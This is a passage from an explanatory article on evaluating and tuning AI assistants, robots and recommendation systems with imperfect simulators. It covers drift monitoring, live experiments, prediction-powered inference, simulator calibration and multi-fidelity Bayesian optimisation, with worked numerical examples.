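After a switch, the search keeps what it has learned but gives the simulated results less weight. On one training task, a version without simulators took 1.19 times as long to converge. In another test, Shong and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the predictions. The search slowed but still found a configuration close to the best at the highest noise level, because it switched to real measurement.

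The rule works well if predictions get worse across all configurations, as they did in that test. But the average error can be small even when the prediction for the leading candidate is far off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 5% and the developer checks ten configurations. The simulator predicts 8.0 seconds per training step for the leader, which really takes 10.0, an error of 20%. The other nine errors are about 2%, so the average is about 4% and the search keeps using the simulator. The runner-up is predicted to take 8.5 seconds and really takes 8.7, so the search favors a configuration that is 15% slower.

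The average error can also be misleadingly large. If the simulator underestimates every configuration's time by 30%, the rule triggers a switch even though the ranking is perfect. A better rule for choosing a configuration would measure the top few configurations at every check, and switch if their measured order differed from the simulated one. AutoScout prioritises the leading candidates for real measurement, but only after the average error has triggered the switch.

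### What to check first at the chosen configuration

The winning configuration is the first one to test on real cases, since a search tends to select configurations that the simulator overrates. A large error also takes fewer real trials to detect. Configuration B won the customer-service example with 86% success in simulation but succeeded in only 65% of real cases. By the first formula, about 41 real trials would have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, compared with 247 for A's smaller gap.

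The developer should then compare the winner with its closest rival. B leads A by 6 points in simulation but trails by 7 in reality. About 200 real trials of each would show that the simulated lead is wrong. Showing that A is better in reality would take about 690 of each, because the difference to detect is 7 points instead of 13.

If that is too many, the developer can start by testing what the winner does differently. If B wins because it asks several questions before acting, even a few dozen real conversations may show whether customers stay to answer them.

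## What can monitoring miss, and when is an experiment worth its cost?

A monitor compares real results with predictions, but only for the configuration that customers are using. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing language-model applications, describes online monitoring as a way to detect drift in production. This works only if the drift affects the current configuration's results, so a monitor would miss drift that affects only unused configurations.

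Parikh and colleagues illustrate the problem with a retailer that fits a demand model to past sales and uses it to decide how much each store should order. If a store keeps its old order size and sells out, its sales figures would be the same even if demand had doubled, so they can't show whether a larger order would have sold too.

The same thing can happen to a deployed assistant. Suppose a company released a prompt telling the assistant to act at once, because simulated customers left when it asked questions first. If real customers are now willing to answer questions, the logs won't show it, because the assistant never asks any. The logs also depend on what customers have learned to request. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users and the model together determine which prompts occur in a live test, whereas a benchmark uses a fixed set. If the assistant handles complicated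 refunds badly, customers may stop asking for them, and the logs will understate how many people want them.

### Visible and invisible drift

In Parikh and colleagues' model, an unrecorded condition, such as the level of demand, affects the result of each action. Drift is a change in how common each condition is. The team calls a drift hidden if, in some situation, the best action becomes one that the current policy doesn't take there. A hidden drift is visible if the on-policy data (real data produced only by the configuration now in use) still determine the new best action, and invisible otherwise.

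Monitoring can detect a hidden drift when the results of one action reveal something about another. Suppose a store stocks one item a day and has no customers on quiet days and three on busy days. The share of days with a sale is then the share of busy days, so the retailer can calculate whether a larger order would pay. If there are also normal days, with one customer each, the store sells one item on both normal and busy days. Busy days can then replace normal ones without changing its sales, so monitoring can't detect that drift.

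The calculation for the first case works only because the retailer knows how many items each kind of day could sell. A company rarely knows how each kind of customer would respond to a prompt it has never tried, so it should expect more of the drift to be invisible.

### Four strategies and one budget

Parikh and colleagues compare four responses to possible drift, which differ in how much loss the operator will accept from trying actions that the recalibrated simulator does not currently rank best. The simulator estimates this loss before each trial, and a budget limits the total.

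| Strategy | Budget for simulated loss | What the operator does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the policy | Zero | Follows the original simulator's best policy and never updates it |
| Recalibrate | Zero | Updates the simulator from on-policy data and follows its new best policy |
| Experiment | Limited | Tries other actions at random on a sample of stores, for a period fixed in advance |
| Explore | Unlimited | May try other actions at any store at any time |

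For example, if the simulator predicts that testing a larger order would lose $2 per store, a budget of $60 allows a test in 30 stores.

Results from an experiment are also easier to interpret than results from exploration. Suppose a larger order would earn an extra $10 at busy stores and $2 at quiet ones, and there are equal numbers of each, so the average gain is $6. An exploring strategy learns from early results and tries the larger order at 80% of busy stores but only 20% of quiet ones, so the average gain in its trials is $8.40. The retailer can correct this by dividing each result by the probability that the store would receive the larger order, but only if every store had some chance of receiving it. In an experiment that gives every store the same chance, the plain average is right apart from noise.

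### The loss from never trying anything else

Parikh and colleagues prove that if the simulator is exactly right, no strategy, even one that adapts to everything the operator observes, does better on average than the policy that performs best in the simulator. This is a strong assumption, because the simulator has to be right about the actions the policy never takes as well as the ones it does.

But if an untried action improves, the loss can grow with the square of the time. Their proof uses an example with two actions, illustrated here with invented numbers. A store's usual order earns $100 a day. A larger order would earn $90 a day at first, plus $1 for every day that the store keeps its usual order, perhaps because more of the disappointed customers would come back. After ten days, the two orders would earn the same. The table compares never switching with switching once at the best possible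 time.

| Total days | Switch after | Extra profit per day after switching | Loss from never switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 days | $20 | $400 |
| 90 | 50 days | $40 | $1,600 |
| 170 | 90 days | $80 | $6,400 |

The time since the two orders were equally good doubles with each row, from 40 to 80 to 160 days, while the loss quadruples. The loss grows faster because a longer delay increases both the average daily loss and the number of days over which it accumulates.

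Recalibrating every day doesn't help here. The usual order keeps earning the predicted $100. The simulator updates its estimate for each order only from that order's results, so it keeps predicting $90 for the larger order.

The example is deliberately unfavourable. Real demand eventually levels off, and the loss then grows only in proportion to time. The comparison also assumes that someone knew in advance when to switch. If the drift is visible, a retailer whose model links the results of different orders can avoid much of the loss just by recalibrating the model.

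### Why detection has a cost

No monitor can detect a change that affects only actions the current policy never takes or situations it never reaches. The records have the same probabilities with or without such a change, so any monitor raises an alarm equally often in both cases. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate therefore has only a 5% chance of raising an alarm when the change occurs. This limit applies to the betting test and CUSUM from the previous section, however long they run.

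The operator therefore has to try the action, which loses value if the action is still worse. Suppose each trial loses at least c if nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues prove that the expected loss in that case is at least

c × (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If c is $10, an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false-alarm rate costs at least $7.50. This minimum is low because it allows for a single trial settling the question, but noisy results usually require many trials. In the earlier customer-service example, showing a 7-point difference between configurations A and B took about 690 real conversations with each. If B is still 7 points worse and the company already uses A, giving B to 690 customers leaves about 48 more cases unresolved.

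A budget can also be too small to be useful. If each trial would lose at least $10 and the total budget is $4, the detection rate can be at most 40 percentage points higher than the false-alarm rate.

Whether the trial is worth running depends on how many later customers would benefit. Suppose B is now either 7 percentage points better than A or 7 points worse, and the trial has an 80% chance of revealing an improvement. If 100,000 conversations follow, switching to a better B would resolve 7,000 more cases, so the trial is worth running even if the chance that B is better is only about 1%. If only 1,000 conversations follow, that chance must be at least about 32%. Parikh and colleagues also find that a useful test is more valuable when its result applies to more units and there is more time left to use it.

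### The vending-machine study

To compare the strategies, Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines in nine zones for 1,024 days. Each day, the operator chose one of six orders for each machine without knowing whether underlying demand was low, medium or high. The team varied how fast demand shifted, how many zones the shift affected, how much of it showed in the sales records, and how much it cost when an order didn't sell. In the low-cost version, unsold items stayed saleable for four more days. In the high-cost version, they lasted one more day, and the operator paid more for disposal and for orders from the warehouse.

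When mistakes did little harm, extra data made little difference. The original policy already kept the machines nearly full, and no strategy improved on it by more than about 4%.

The table shows results for expensive mistakes, as percentage gains or losses relative to keeping the original policy. The first two rows are medians over five speeds of change, in cases where demand rose above what the policy stocked. The team tested two forms of exploration. UCB favours orders with little data, while Thompson sampling draws a random plausible estimate for each order and acts on it.

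| Change in demand | Recalibrate | Experiment | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in one zone | +16% | +11% | −5% | −42% |
| Rises in eight zones | +51% | +72% | +35% | +50% |
| No change | +1% | −1% | −26% | −95% |

Recalibration did best when demand rose in only one zone. Experiments did worse in that case partly because two of every three tests took place in zones where nothing had changed. When the rise was widespread, experiments had the highest median. Their lead over recalibration was largest, at 21 percentage points, when the shift took about 23 days to reach its halfway point. Thompson sampling did best when the shift was slowest.

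When nothing had changed, exploration cost far more than experiments. Recalibration still gained slightly, because a machine's stock gives some information about its demand that the original simulator did not use.

Keeping the original policy was also sometimes best. When the shift included a slow fall in demand in one zone, recalibration could do 1% to 3% worse than no update. It pooled data from neighbouring zones, so it wrongly lowered its demand estimates for zones where demand had not fallen. Without that pooling, recalibration beat the original policy in the same cases.

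Experiments also lost their advantage over recalibration when demand kept shifting back and forth. In a smaller fleet of 27 machines, they led by 25 points after a single lasting shift, but by only 2 points when the shift reversed every 256 days, and not at all when it reversed every 128 days.

Tests drawn at random did about as well as the tests that the simulator ranked highest from the same list. When the rise was widespread, the random tests gained 73% and the simulator's choices gained 72%. The simulator was more useful for deciding whether to test at all than for choosing which test to run. When nothing had changed, the random tests lost 3.0% in the large fleet, compared with 1.1% for the simulator's choices.

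All the evidence comes from one simulated business, and some design choices favour experiments. The team chose some settings for its main experimental strategy using nine of the 25 cases in each group, then reported results on all 25. It tuned UCB on a group with cheap mistakes and didn't retune it for expensive ones. On the other hand, the simulation gave recalibration an unusual advantage, because the recalibrated model used the exact effect of each level of demand on the result of every order.

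That knowledge also limits what the study shows about invisible drift. After the widespread shift had finished, recalibration could find the right orders from on-policy data, although it couldn't determine the exact mix of demand levels. The advantage of experimenting in the large fleet therefore came mainly from learning sooner. The advantage might be larger if recalibration could never find the right action, but the main comparison doesn't test that case.

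### Trial releases and small shares of traffic

Many companies already run small live trials. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a canary release, in which a new version receives perhaps 10% of live traffic while the old version serves the rest. If the new version's results get worse, the system automatically returns to the old one. *A/B Agent* (2026) reports trials of recommendation strategies in which each round used 10% of real traffic, with a control group of the same size.

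A canary release usually tests only the version that won offline, so a company has to give a rejected configuration some traffic too if it wants to know whether that configuration scored too low in the simulator. The best candidates are ones whose low scores depend on a doubtful assumption, such as the prompt that lost because simulated customers wouldn't answer questions. One trial before release isn't enough, because drift can begin later, when every record comes from the released version. The main experimental strategy in the vending-machine study considered new tests every 28 days.

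A company can also vary many features of an assistant at once. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) suggests prompting a model to choose characteristics such as tone, emoji use and response length at random, because a company can learn little about alternatives from the logs of an assistant that always behaves the same way. Giving every user these random variations is exploration, and it makes sense only if an unsuitable response does little harm. The company can run this as an experiment instead by limiting the variations to a small random share of conversations for a fixed period.

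That share is harder to set, because the simulator that estimates the loss from a trial may be wrong about the action being tested. Parikh and colleagues prove that the expected real loss stays within the budget if the recalibrated simulator is correct. Otherwise, the loss can exceed the budget by an amount that grows with the simulator's errors and the number of units tested. Their experiments also run for the full planned period, even if the results are bad. An operator could use the simulated loss to choose the initial share and real results to decide whether to stop early. Neither step protects against a rare but severe failure, which may not appear in the trial until it has harmed someone.

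The trial also has to measure what would happen if everyone received the new version. Parikh and colleagues assume that an action at one unit doesn't affect the others, which is false for two shops that share customers. If two versions of a booking assistant compete for the same seats, the faster one will look better partly because it takes seats from the other version's customers. That part of its advantage would disappear if everyone used it. A short trial can also mislead, because customers who learned from the old assistant not to ask for complicated refunds may need several weeks to discover that the new one can handle them.

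## How can a few real trials correct the simulator or guide the search?

Real trials can be useful even when a developer has too few to choose a configuration by real results alone. They can correct one configuration's simulated score, help repair the simulator, or guide a search that runs mostly in simulation. Each use can also backfire if simulated results are only weakly related to real ones.

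### Correcting one configuration's score

In the customer-service example, configuration A succeeds in 80% of simulated cases and 72% of real ones. Suppose the company can afford 50 real trials of it. Their average is an unbiased estimate of the real success rate, but its standard error is 6.3 percentage points. The average of a thousand simulated trials would be much more precise, but it would estimate the simulated success rate of 80% instead of the real rate of 72%.

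Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines the two. Scientists have used it to sort galaxies by shape, for example, with a few labels from people and many more from a computer-vision model. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, apply it to robots in a method called SureSim:

1. Draw a random sample of the cases that the system will face.
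2. Run the configuration on all of them in the simulator.
3. Choose some of the cases at random and run those in reality too.
4. Take the average simulated result and add the average paired difference, real minus simulated.

Let Yᵢ be the real result in case i and Fᵢ the simulated one. If n cases have both results and N have only a simulated one, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/N) · Σ Fⱼ + (1/n) · Σ (Yᵢ − Fᵢ)

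where the first sum covers the N cases and the second covers the n pairs. The first average estimates S and the second estimates V − S, so the total is right on average however wrong the simulator is. For configuration A, the simulated average is about 80%, the paired difference is about −8 points, and the estimate is about 72%. SureSim's standard version also includes the paired runs in the first average, which makes little difference here.

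The standard error of the estimate is

√(Var(Y − F)/n + Var(F)/N)

If real and simulated results usually agree, their difference varies little, so a few pairs are enough to estimate its average well. But if they are unrelated, subtracting the simulated result only adds more noise to the real one. The table covers configuration A, with 50 pairs and 1,000 further simulated trials.

| Correlation within pairs | Standard error | Real trials that would be equally precise alone |
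|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 points | about 124 |
| 0.60 | 5.6 points | about 65 |
| 0.30 | 7.2 points | about 38 |

With these success rates, the correlation can be at most 0.80, which requires every real success to be a simulated success too. Below a correlation of about 0.47, the company would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the simulator. Running more simulations hardly helps, because the 50 pairs limit the precision. Even with unlimited simulated trials, the standard error at a correlation of 0.80 would only fall to 3.8 points.

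A developer can reduce the harm from a weak simulator by multiplying every simulated result by a weight between 0 and 1. When the correlation between simulated and real results is 0.30, the best weight is about 0.32 and the standard error is 6.1 points, slightly lower than with real trials alone. But the developer has to estimate the weight from the same few pairs of real and simulated results. Badithela and colleagues tested a related method, control variates, and found that adding simulations could make its intervals contain the true value less often.

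The correction can also change which configuration the company chooses. Configuration B scores 86% in simulation but 65% in reality, so a large simulation would almost always rank it above A. If the company corrects both scores with 50 pairs each, and the pairs agree as closely as possible, A comes out ahead about 84% of the time. With 50 real trials of each and no simulator, A comes out ahead about 78% of the time.

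### What SureSim saved

SureSim's confidence intervals are valid even when the simulator is inaccurate, provided three conditions hold. The cases must be independent draws from the distribution that matters, the developer must choose at random which of them to run as real trials, and the scores must have known limits. Running real trials only on convenient cases breaks the second condition.

The team tested robot policies that pick up an object and put it somewhere else. It collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. To make each real result agree more closely with its simulated pair, the team used the same random seed in both settings and averaged 20 simulated runs with slightly different starting positions. In each test, it used 60 pairs and calculated a 90% confidence interval for the policy's average score, on a scale from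 0 to 1.

For the first policy, the paired results had a correlation of 0.72, and adding 700 simulations reduced the interval's width from 0.187 to 0.16. Because the width shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials, reaching 0.16 with real trials alone would take over a third more of them. Badithela and colleagues report needing more than 25% fewer real trials for this policy, and more than 20% fewer for a second policy with a correlation of 0.59.

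The saving disappeared when they excluded the hardest of the second policy's four starting positions. The correlation fell to about −0.05, and none of their methods beat real trials alone. The simulator apparently predicted that this position was hard, but very little about which objects the robot would drop. A developer should therefore measure the correlation on the kind of cases that matter before running thousands of simulations.

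The experiment also departs from SureSim's first condition. No large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists, so the extra simulated objects came from a separate library. If the policy did 5 points better in simulation on the library's objects than on the models of the real ones, the estimate would be about 5 points too high, and the interval wouldn't reflect this error.

### Does the interval cover the winner of a search?

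These intervals apply to a configuration that the developer chose before looking at the results. Suppose the developer instead corrects the scores of 16 equally good configurations, each with a standard error of 4.0 points, and picks the highest. By the earlier calculation for lucky winners, that corrected score is about 7 points too high on average. An ordinary 90% interval around it would miss the true value about 56% of the time.

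The simplest solution is to choose the winner first and then draw new cases for both its simulated and real trials. If the company has to use the original trials, it can widen all 16 intervals by about two-thirds, which gives at least a 90% chance that every interval, including the winner's, contains its true value.

### Repairing the simulator

Correcting a score helps with only one configuration, but calibration changes the simulator itself, so it can also make scores more accurate for configurations that have had no real trials. Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* defines calibration as fitting a model to observed data by adjusting its unknown parameters. These parameters describe the simulated world, such as friction or customers' patience, and are separate from the settings in θ.

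In simplified form, their framework from the first section is

yᵢ = m(xᵢ, t) + b(xᵢ) + eᵢ

where y is a real measurement under conditions x, m is the simulator's prediction with parameters t, b is the discrepancy that remains even with the best parameters, and e is noise. Chkrebtii (2018), in *Bayesian inference for computer experiments*, also sets out the simpler model without b, in which every difference between simulator and reality has to come from wrong parameters or noise. *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction* follows Kennedy and O'Hagan in keeping the discrepancy separate, along with the uncertainty due to having only a limited number of simulator runs.

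An invented example shows why leaving out b is risky. One prompt takes five turns and succeeds with 80% of simulated customers, while another takes 15 turns and succeeds with 90%. One real customer in ten can't find the order number and neither prompt can help, so the real success rates are 72% and 81%. The simulator has no such customers, and its only adjustable parameter is the share of customers who leave at each turn, which starts at zero.

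The company has real results only for the five-turn prompt, so it adjusts the simulator's departure rate until the simulator gives 72% for that prompt. A rate of 2.1% per turn matches exactly, because 90% of customers then stay for five turns. But only 73% stay for 15 turns, so the calibrated simulator predicts a 66% success rate for the longer prompt and ranks it second. Before calibration, the simulator was wrong about both success rates but ranked the prompts correctly.

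A discrepancy term allows for a cause of the failures other than impatience. Results from one prompt can't show which explanation is right, so the prediction for the longer prompt should range from about 66% to 81%. About 50 real trials of the longer prompt would usually show which is right, according to the earlier formula for detecting a wrong score. Another 50 trials of the five-turn prompt wouldn't help, because both explanations predict 72% for it.

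*ASBI* (Kim and Matsubara, 2025) automates the choice of informative trials. A robot repeatedly performs the action expected to most reduce uncertainty about the simulator's parameters, then updates its estimates of them. Kim and Matsubara used this method to fit simulated particles to real beads and gravel that the robot poured from a bucket. However, the method assumes that the simulator and reality follow the same dynamics. In the customer-service example, it might sensibly choose longer conversations, but the simulator would still have no parameter for missing order numbers.

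### Can wrong parameters fit the data?

*VID2SID* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a simulator from video. It sends the same movement commands to a real robot and a simulated one. A model that can interpret video then compares the recordings, describes the difference, and proposes new simulator parameters. In one case it described a simulated robot finger as too slow and too heavily damped, and its changes reduced the average position error from 50.1 to 20.7 pixels. Other methods in the comparison, including Bayesian optimisation and random search, used only the size of the error.

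The team first calibrated one simulation to another whose parameters were known, so it could check the estimates. VID2SID's estimates were off by an average of 8.7% for a robot finger and 12.4% for a soft tentacle, while the other methods' average errors ranged from 28% to 98%. Yet all the methods reproduced the tentacle's movements about equally well, with position errors between 8.9 and 11.7 pixels.

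The errors in the parameters had offset one another. For example, making the tentacle both heavier and stiffer may barely change how it swings. The team measured the position errors on movements it had not used for calibration, so even a held-out test would not have revealed the wrong parameters. These parameters do no harm as long as the robot makes similar movements, but they might mislead a developer who wants to predict how the tentacle would behave with a weight on its tip.

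On real hardware, VID2SID had the lowest average error for the finger, at 10.9 pixels, compared with 12.1 for the next-best method. Its three calibration runs gave errors of 4.9, 8.2 and 19.5 pixels, so this lead could easily be due to chance. For the tentacle in air, an evolutionary method did slightly better than VID2SID.

The researchers then put the tentacle underwater, fixed the parameters of its body, and let each method adjust only three parameters of the water. All the methods ended with errors between about 72 and 81 pixels. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the simulator's simple drag model limited accuracy, because no choice of parameters removed the error. That is plausible, but all the methods also used the same fixed body parameters, which had left errors of about 49 pixels in air, so errors in those parameters may account for some of the underwater error.

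### Searching with simulated and live tests

An inaccurate simulator can still help a developer find a good configuration. The developer can fit a statistical model of how simulated and real scores are related, then use both kinds of score to predict the real scores of untried configurations. Letham and Bakshy (2019) did this for Facebook's News Feed in *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation*. The feed ranks posts by combining predictions, such as how likely a user is to comment, and the team wanted to tune the weights and rules that combine them.

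Its simulator replayed users' sessions with different weights, applied the existing prediction models to the posts that would have appeared, and added up the predicted comments and other events. It generally overestimated the effects of changes, and its errors were larger for configurations further from the current one. The simulated and live results rose and fell together, but that wasn't enough to choose a configuration, because some outcomes had to stay above fixed limits. The simulator had to predict the values of those outcomes as well as rank the configurations.

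The team used a multi-task Gaussian process, which extends the Gaussian process from ordinary Bayesian optimisation to several sources of scores. If both sources have the same spread, the covariance between the live score of θ and the simulated score of θ′ is

r · k(θ, θ′)

where k is the usual kernel and r is the correlation between the sources. With r = 1, a simulated result counts as much as a live one. With r = 0, the model predicts live scores from live results alone.

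Suppose that, before any tests, simulated and live scores both have a mean of 75 and a standard deviation of 10, that r is 0.9, and that tests have no noise. Two configurations, one length scale apart, both score 85 in simulation. The model predicts a live score of 84 for each, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If the first then scores 70 in a live test, the prediction for the second falls to 75.5. The low score is evidence that the simulator scores configurations in that region too high, so the model applies part of the correction to the second configuration.

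This works only if the bias changes about as smoothly as the score, as it seemed to do for the News Feed. A simulator with a loophole, such as the one that let robots slide along walls, may be accurate for one configuration and badly wrong for a very similar one that exploits the loophole.

### How much the simulator helped at Facebook

The search ran in rounds:

1. Test 20 configurations live and 100 in the simulator.
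2. Fit the model to both sets of results.
3. Propose 30 new configurations with high expected improvement over the best live result.
4. Run all 30 in the simulator and refit the model.
5. Test the most promising eight to ten live, then return to step 2.

Step 4 filters out proposals that looked attractive only because their scores were uncertain, so fewer users see a bad configuration.

Letham and Bakshy first checked the model's predictions on 99 outcomes from 11 experiments, each with 10 to 20 parameters. With only 20 live tests, the predictions were usually little better than guessing the average. Adding 100 simulated tests made them useful for most outcomes and never made them worse.

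In one search, Letham and Bakshy tuned 13 parameters with 40 live and 160 simulated tests. None of the first 20 live configurations both met the limits and beat the existing, hand-tuned one, but later rounds found significantly better configurations. They attribute the improvement entirely to the simulator and the joint model, but they didn't run the same live search without them. They also present this search and four others as typical of their successful ones, so these examples don't show how often the method fails.

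The benefit depends on r². Let ε(n) be the average squared prediction error after n tests from a single source. With n_T live tests and n_S simulated ones, the error in predicting live scores is at least, and in practice often close to,

r² · ε(n_T + n_S) + (1 − r²) · ε(n_T)

For example, suppose the error is 0.9 after 20 tests and 0.2 after 120. With 20 live and 100 simulated tests, the formula gives an error of 0.34 if r² is 0.8, but 0.84 if r² is 0.09. For an outcome with r² of 0.8, Letham and Bakshy found that two live tests and 90 simulated ones gave better predictions than 18 live tests. For an outcome with r² of 0.09, the simulator didn't help until there were at least five live tests.

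Even a poorly correlated simulator helped somewhat, because the simulated and live tests shared a kernel. The simulated tests showed which parameters mattered and how quickly scores changed with them, which is hard to learn from 20 live tests in ten dimensions. For the outcome with an r² of 0.09, practically all of the improvement came from this information about the parameters.

The simulator's results also changed over time because it replayed sessions from whatever hour it ran in. The team treated each batch of simulations as a separate source and repeated some configurations in every batch to measure the shift.

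### Guarding against an irrelevant simulator

A search that combines simulated and real tests can do worse than one that uses only real tests. Mikkola, Martinelli and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Unreliable Information Sources*, using one mathematical function to stand in for reality and another for the simulator. Each simulated test used a fifth as much of the search budget as a real one. The combined search found good solutions sooner when the simulator function was a biased version of the real one. But when the two functions were unrelated, it kept using much of its budget on simulated tests and never caught up with the search that used only real ones.

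Their remedy, rMFBO, runs two searches side by side. One uses both sources, while the other proposes what a search with real tests alone would try next. In each round, the algorithm follows the joint search only if two conditions hold:

- The joint model is already fairly certain of the real score of the configuration that the real-only search wants to test.
- The joint search's proposed test would provide enough information, for its cost, about the best real score.

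If either condition fails, the algorithm runs the real test. If both hold, it runs the joint search's test and gives the real-only search a predicted score for the configuration that search had selected. The real-only search can then continue almost as if it had tested that configuration.

Mikkola and colleagues prove what they call a "no harm" theorem. If rMFBO is allowed one extra real test, its final choice is, with high probability, at most slightly worse than the real-only search's. But the bound on how much worse grows exponentially with the number of rounds. With ten settings and five rounds, it already includes a factor of a million. The theorem is therefore useful only in the first few rounds, as they acknowledge, and the main evidence for the method is its test results.

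Those tests were encouraging. On one problem with three sources that each used little of the budget per query, ordinary joint searches spent around 40% of their queries on sources that were irrelevant or not worth the budget they used, while rMFBO mostly avoided them. In another test, which tuned a prediction program using a low-budget source of very high quality, one version of rMFBO did better than the ordinary joint search at first, but its caution made it fall behind in the second half of the budget. All the tests used mathematical functions or small computing tasks, so they don't show how the method would perform with live users.

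These results are compatible with Facebook's. Every round at Facebook included a fixed number of live tests, so even a useless simulator couldn't use up the live budget. In Mikkola and colleagues' main experiments, simulated and real tests shared one budget, and a real test used as much of it as five or ten simulated ones, depending on the problem. The guard is most valuable when simulations use enough of the budget to displace real trials, as they might if each one requires a training run.

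### Learning where the simulator can be trusted

Sylvain Koos and colleagues introduced the transferability approach, which uses real trials to predict where the simulator is accurate. *Crossing the Reality Gap* describes its use on a four-legged robot whose gait depended on two parameters. The researchers first ran ten searches in simulation alone. The best gait from each search covered an average of 1,294 mm in ten simulated seconds but only 411 mm in reality.

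To see why, they ran 5,500 experiments in the simulator and 5,500 on the real robot, covering the whole range of gaits. The simulator had four high-scoring regions, while the real robot seemed to have only one important region. The regions overlapped in one area, where many gaits moved the robot more than 900 mm in both settings, so a search that could stay in that area would not need a better simulator.

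The method finds such areas with about ten real trials:

1. Run a few gaits in both settings and measure how far their paths differ.
2. Fit a simple model that predicts this mismatch from the simulated gait's distance, average height and final direction.
3. Run an evolutionary search with two goals, a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch.
4. Every 20 generations, try the gait that is most unlike the others on the real robot and update the model.
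5. At the end, choose the gait with the longest simulated distance among those whose predicted match is good enough.

Predicting the mismatch between simulator and reality may be easier than predicting the real score. A rule such as "fast, unstable gaits don't transfer" can be enough to avoid the worst errors, whereas predicting how far the robot will travel would require learning much of its physics from a few trials.

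The chosen gaits performed similarly in simulation and reality, and they did better in reality than gaits from the other methods tested, including a 20-trial search on the real robot. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that a gait found with this approach covered 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 metres in reality. But the method did not find the best real gait, which covered about 1.5 metres. It avoids configurations that the simulator gets wrong, including those that perform better in reality than in simulation.

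In the customer-service example, a developer who accepted only configurations with a discrepancy of at most 10 points would exclude B and correctly choose A. The same rule would fail if the simulator overrated all five configurations by 21 points, because it would exclude all of them even though the simulator ranked them correctly.

### Training on many varied simulators

Domain randomisation, which Muratore and colleagues used to train policies on many random versions of a simulator, needs no real outcomes. Developers can also use it to score configurations. In 1997, Nick Jakobi proposed an early form that hid badly modelled effects behind random noise. *Crossing the Reality Gap* objects that he gave no general method for deciding what to vary or by how much.

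In the earlier example, one prompt resolves 80% of simulated cases in five turns and another resolves 90% in 40 turns. If the developer varies the share of customers who leave at each turn evenly between 0% and 2%, the average resolution rates become about 76% and 62%, which favors the five-turn prompt. Choosing it is sensible if nobody knows how patient customers are. But if real customers never leave, it resolves 10 percentage points fewer cases than the 40-turn prompt.

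Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that a policy that has to work across a wide range is usually not the best one for the real system, and that the developer learns nothing about the system's actual properties. The range also covers only the kinds of variation the developer thought of. If none of the simulators include customers without an order number, varying the departure rate won't show how a prompt handles them.

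### Which method suits which budget?

| Real trials available | Suitable method | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| None | Many varied simulators | Reality lies within the chosen variation |
| About ten, each of a different configuration | Transferability approach | The simulator is accurate for some good configurations |
| Dozens, all of one chosen configuration | Prediction-powered inference | Paired results have a correlation of about 0.5 or more |
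| Precise live tests of 20 to 50 configurations | Multi-task Bayesian optimisation | The simulator's bias changes smoothly |
| Hundreds for each finalist | Direct comparison in reality | The finalists include a good configuration |

Calibrating the simulator is worthwhile mainly if the developer will use it for many later decisions. Calibration works best with real trials of several different configurations, because trials of only one may leave in place errors that cancel each other out. If simulations use much of the budget they share with real trials, it is sensible to add a guard like rMFBO's. If early pairs of simulated and real scores are almost uncorrelated, the developer can stop using the simulator's scores, much as AutoScout switches to real measurements.

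Letham and Bakshy note that a single online experiment can require millions of samples, so their 40 tests provided far more data than 40 conversations would. One conversation gives only a success or a failure. With a true success rate of 72%, a single result has a standard deviation of about 45 percentage points, far larger than the differences between good prompts. A small company with only 40 real conversations would therefore learn very little by trying 40 different prompts once each. It would do better to search in simulation and use all 40 conversations to test the winner, which could at least reveal a gap as large as B's 21 points.
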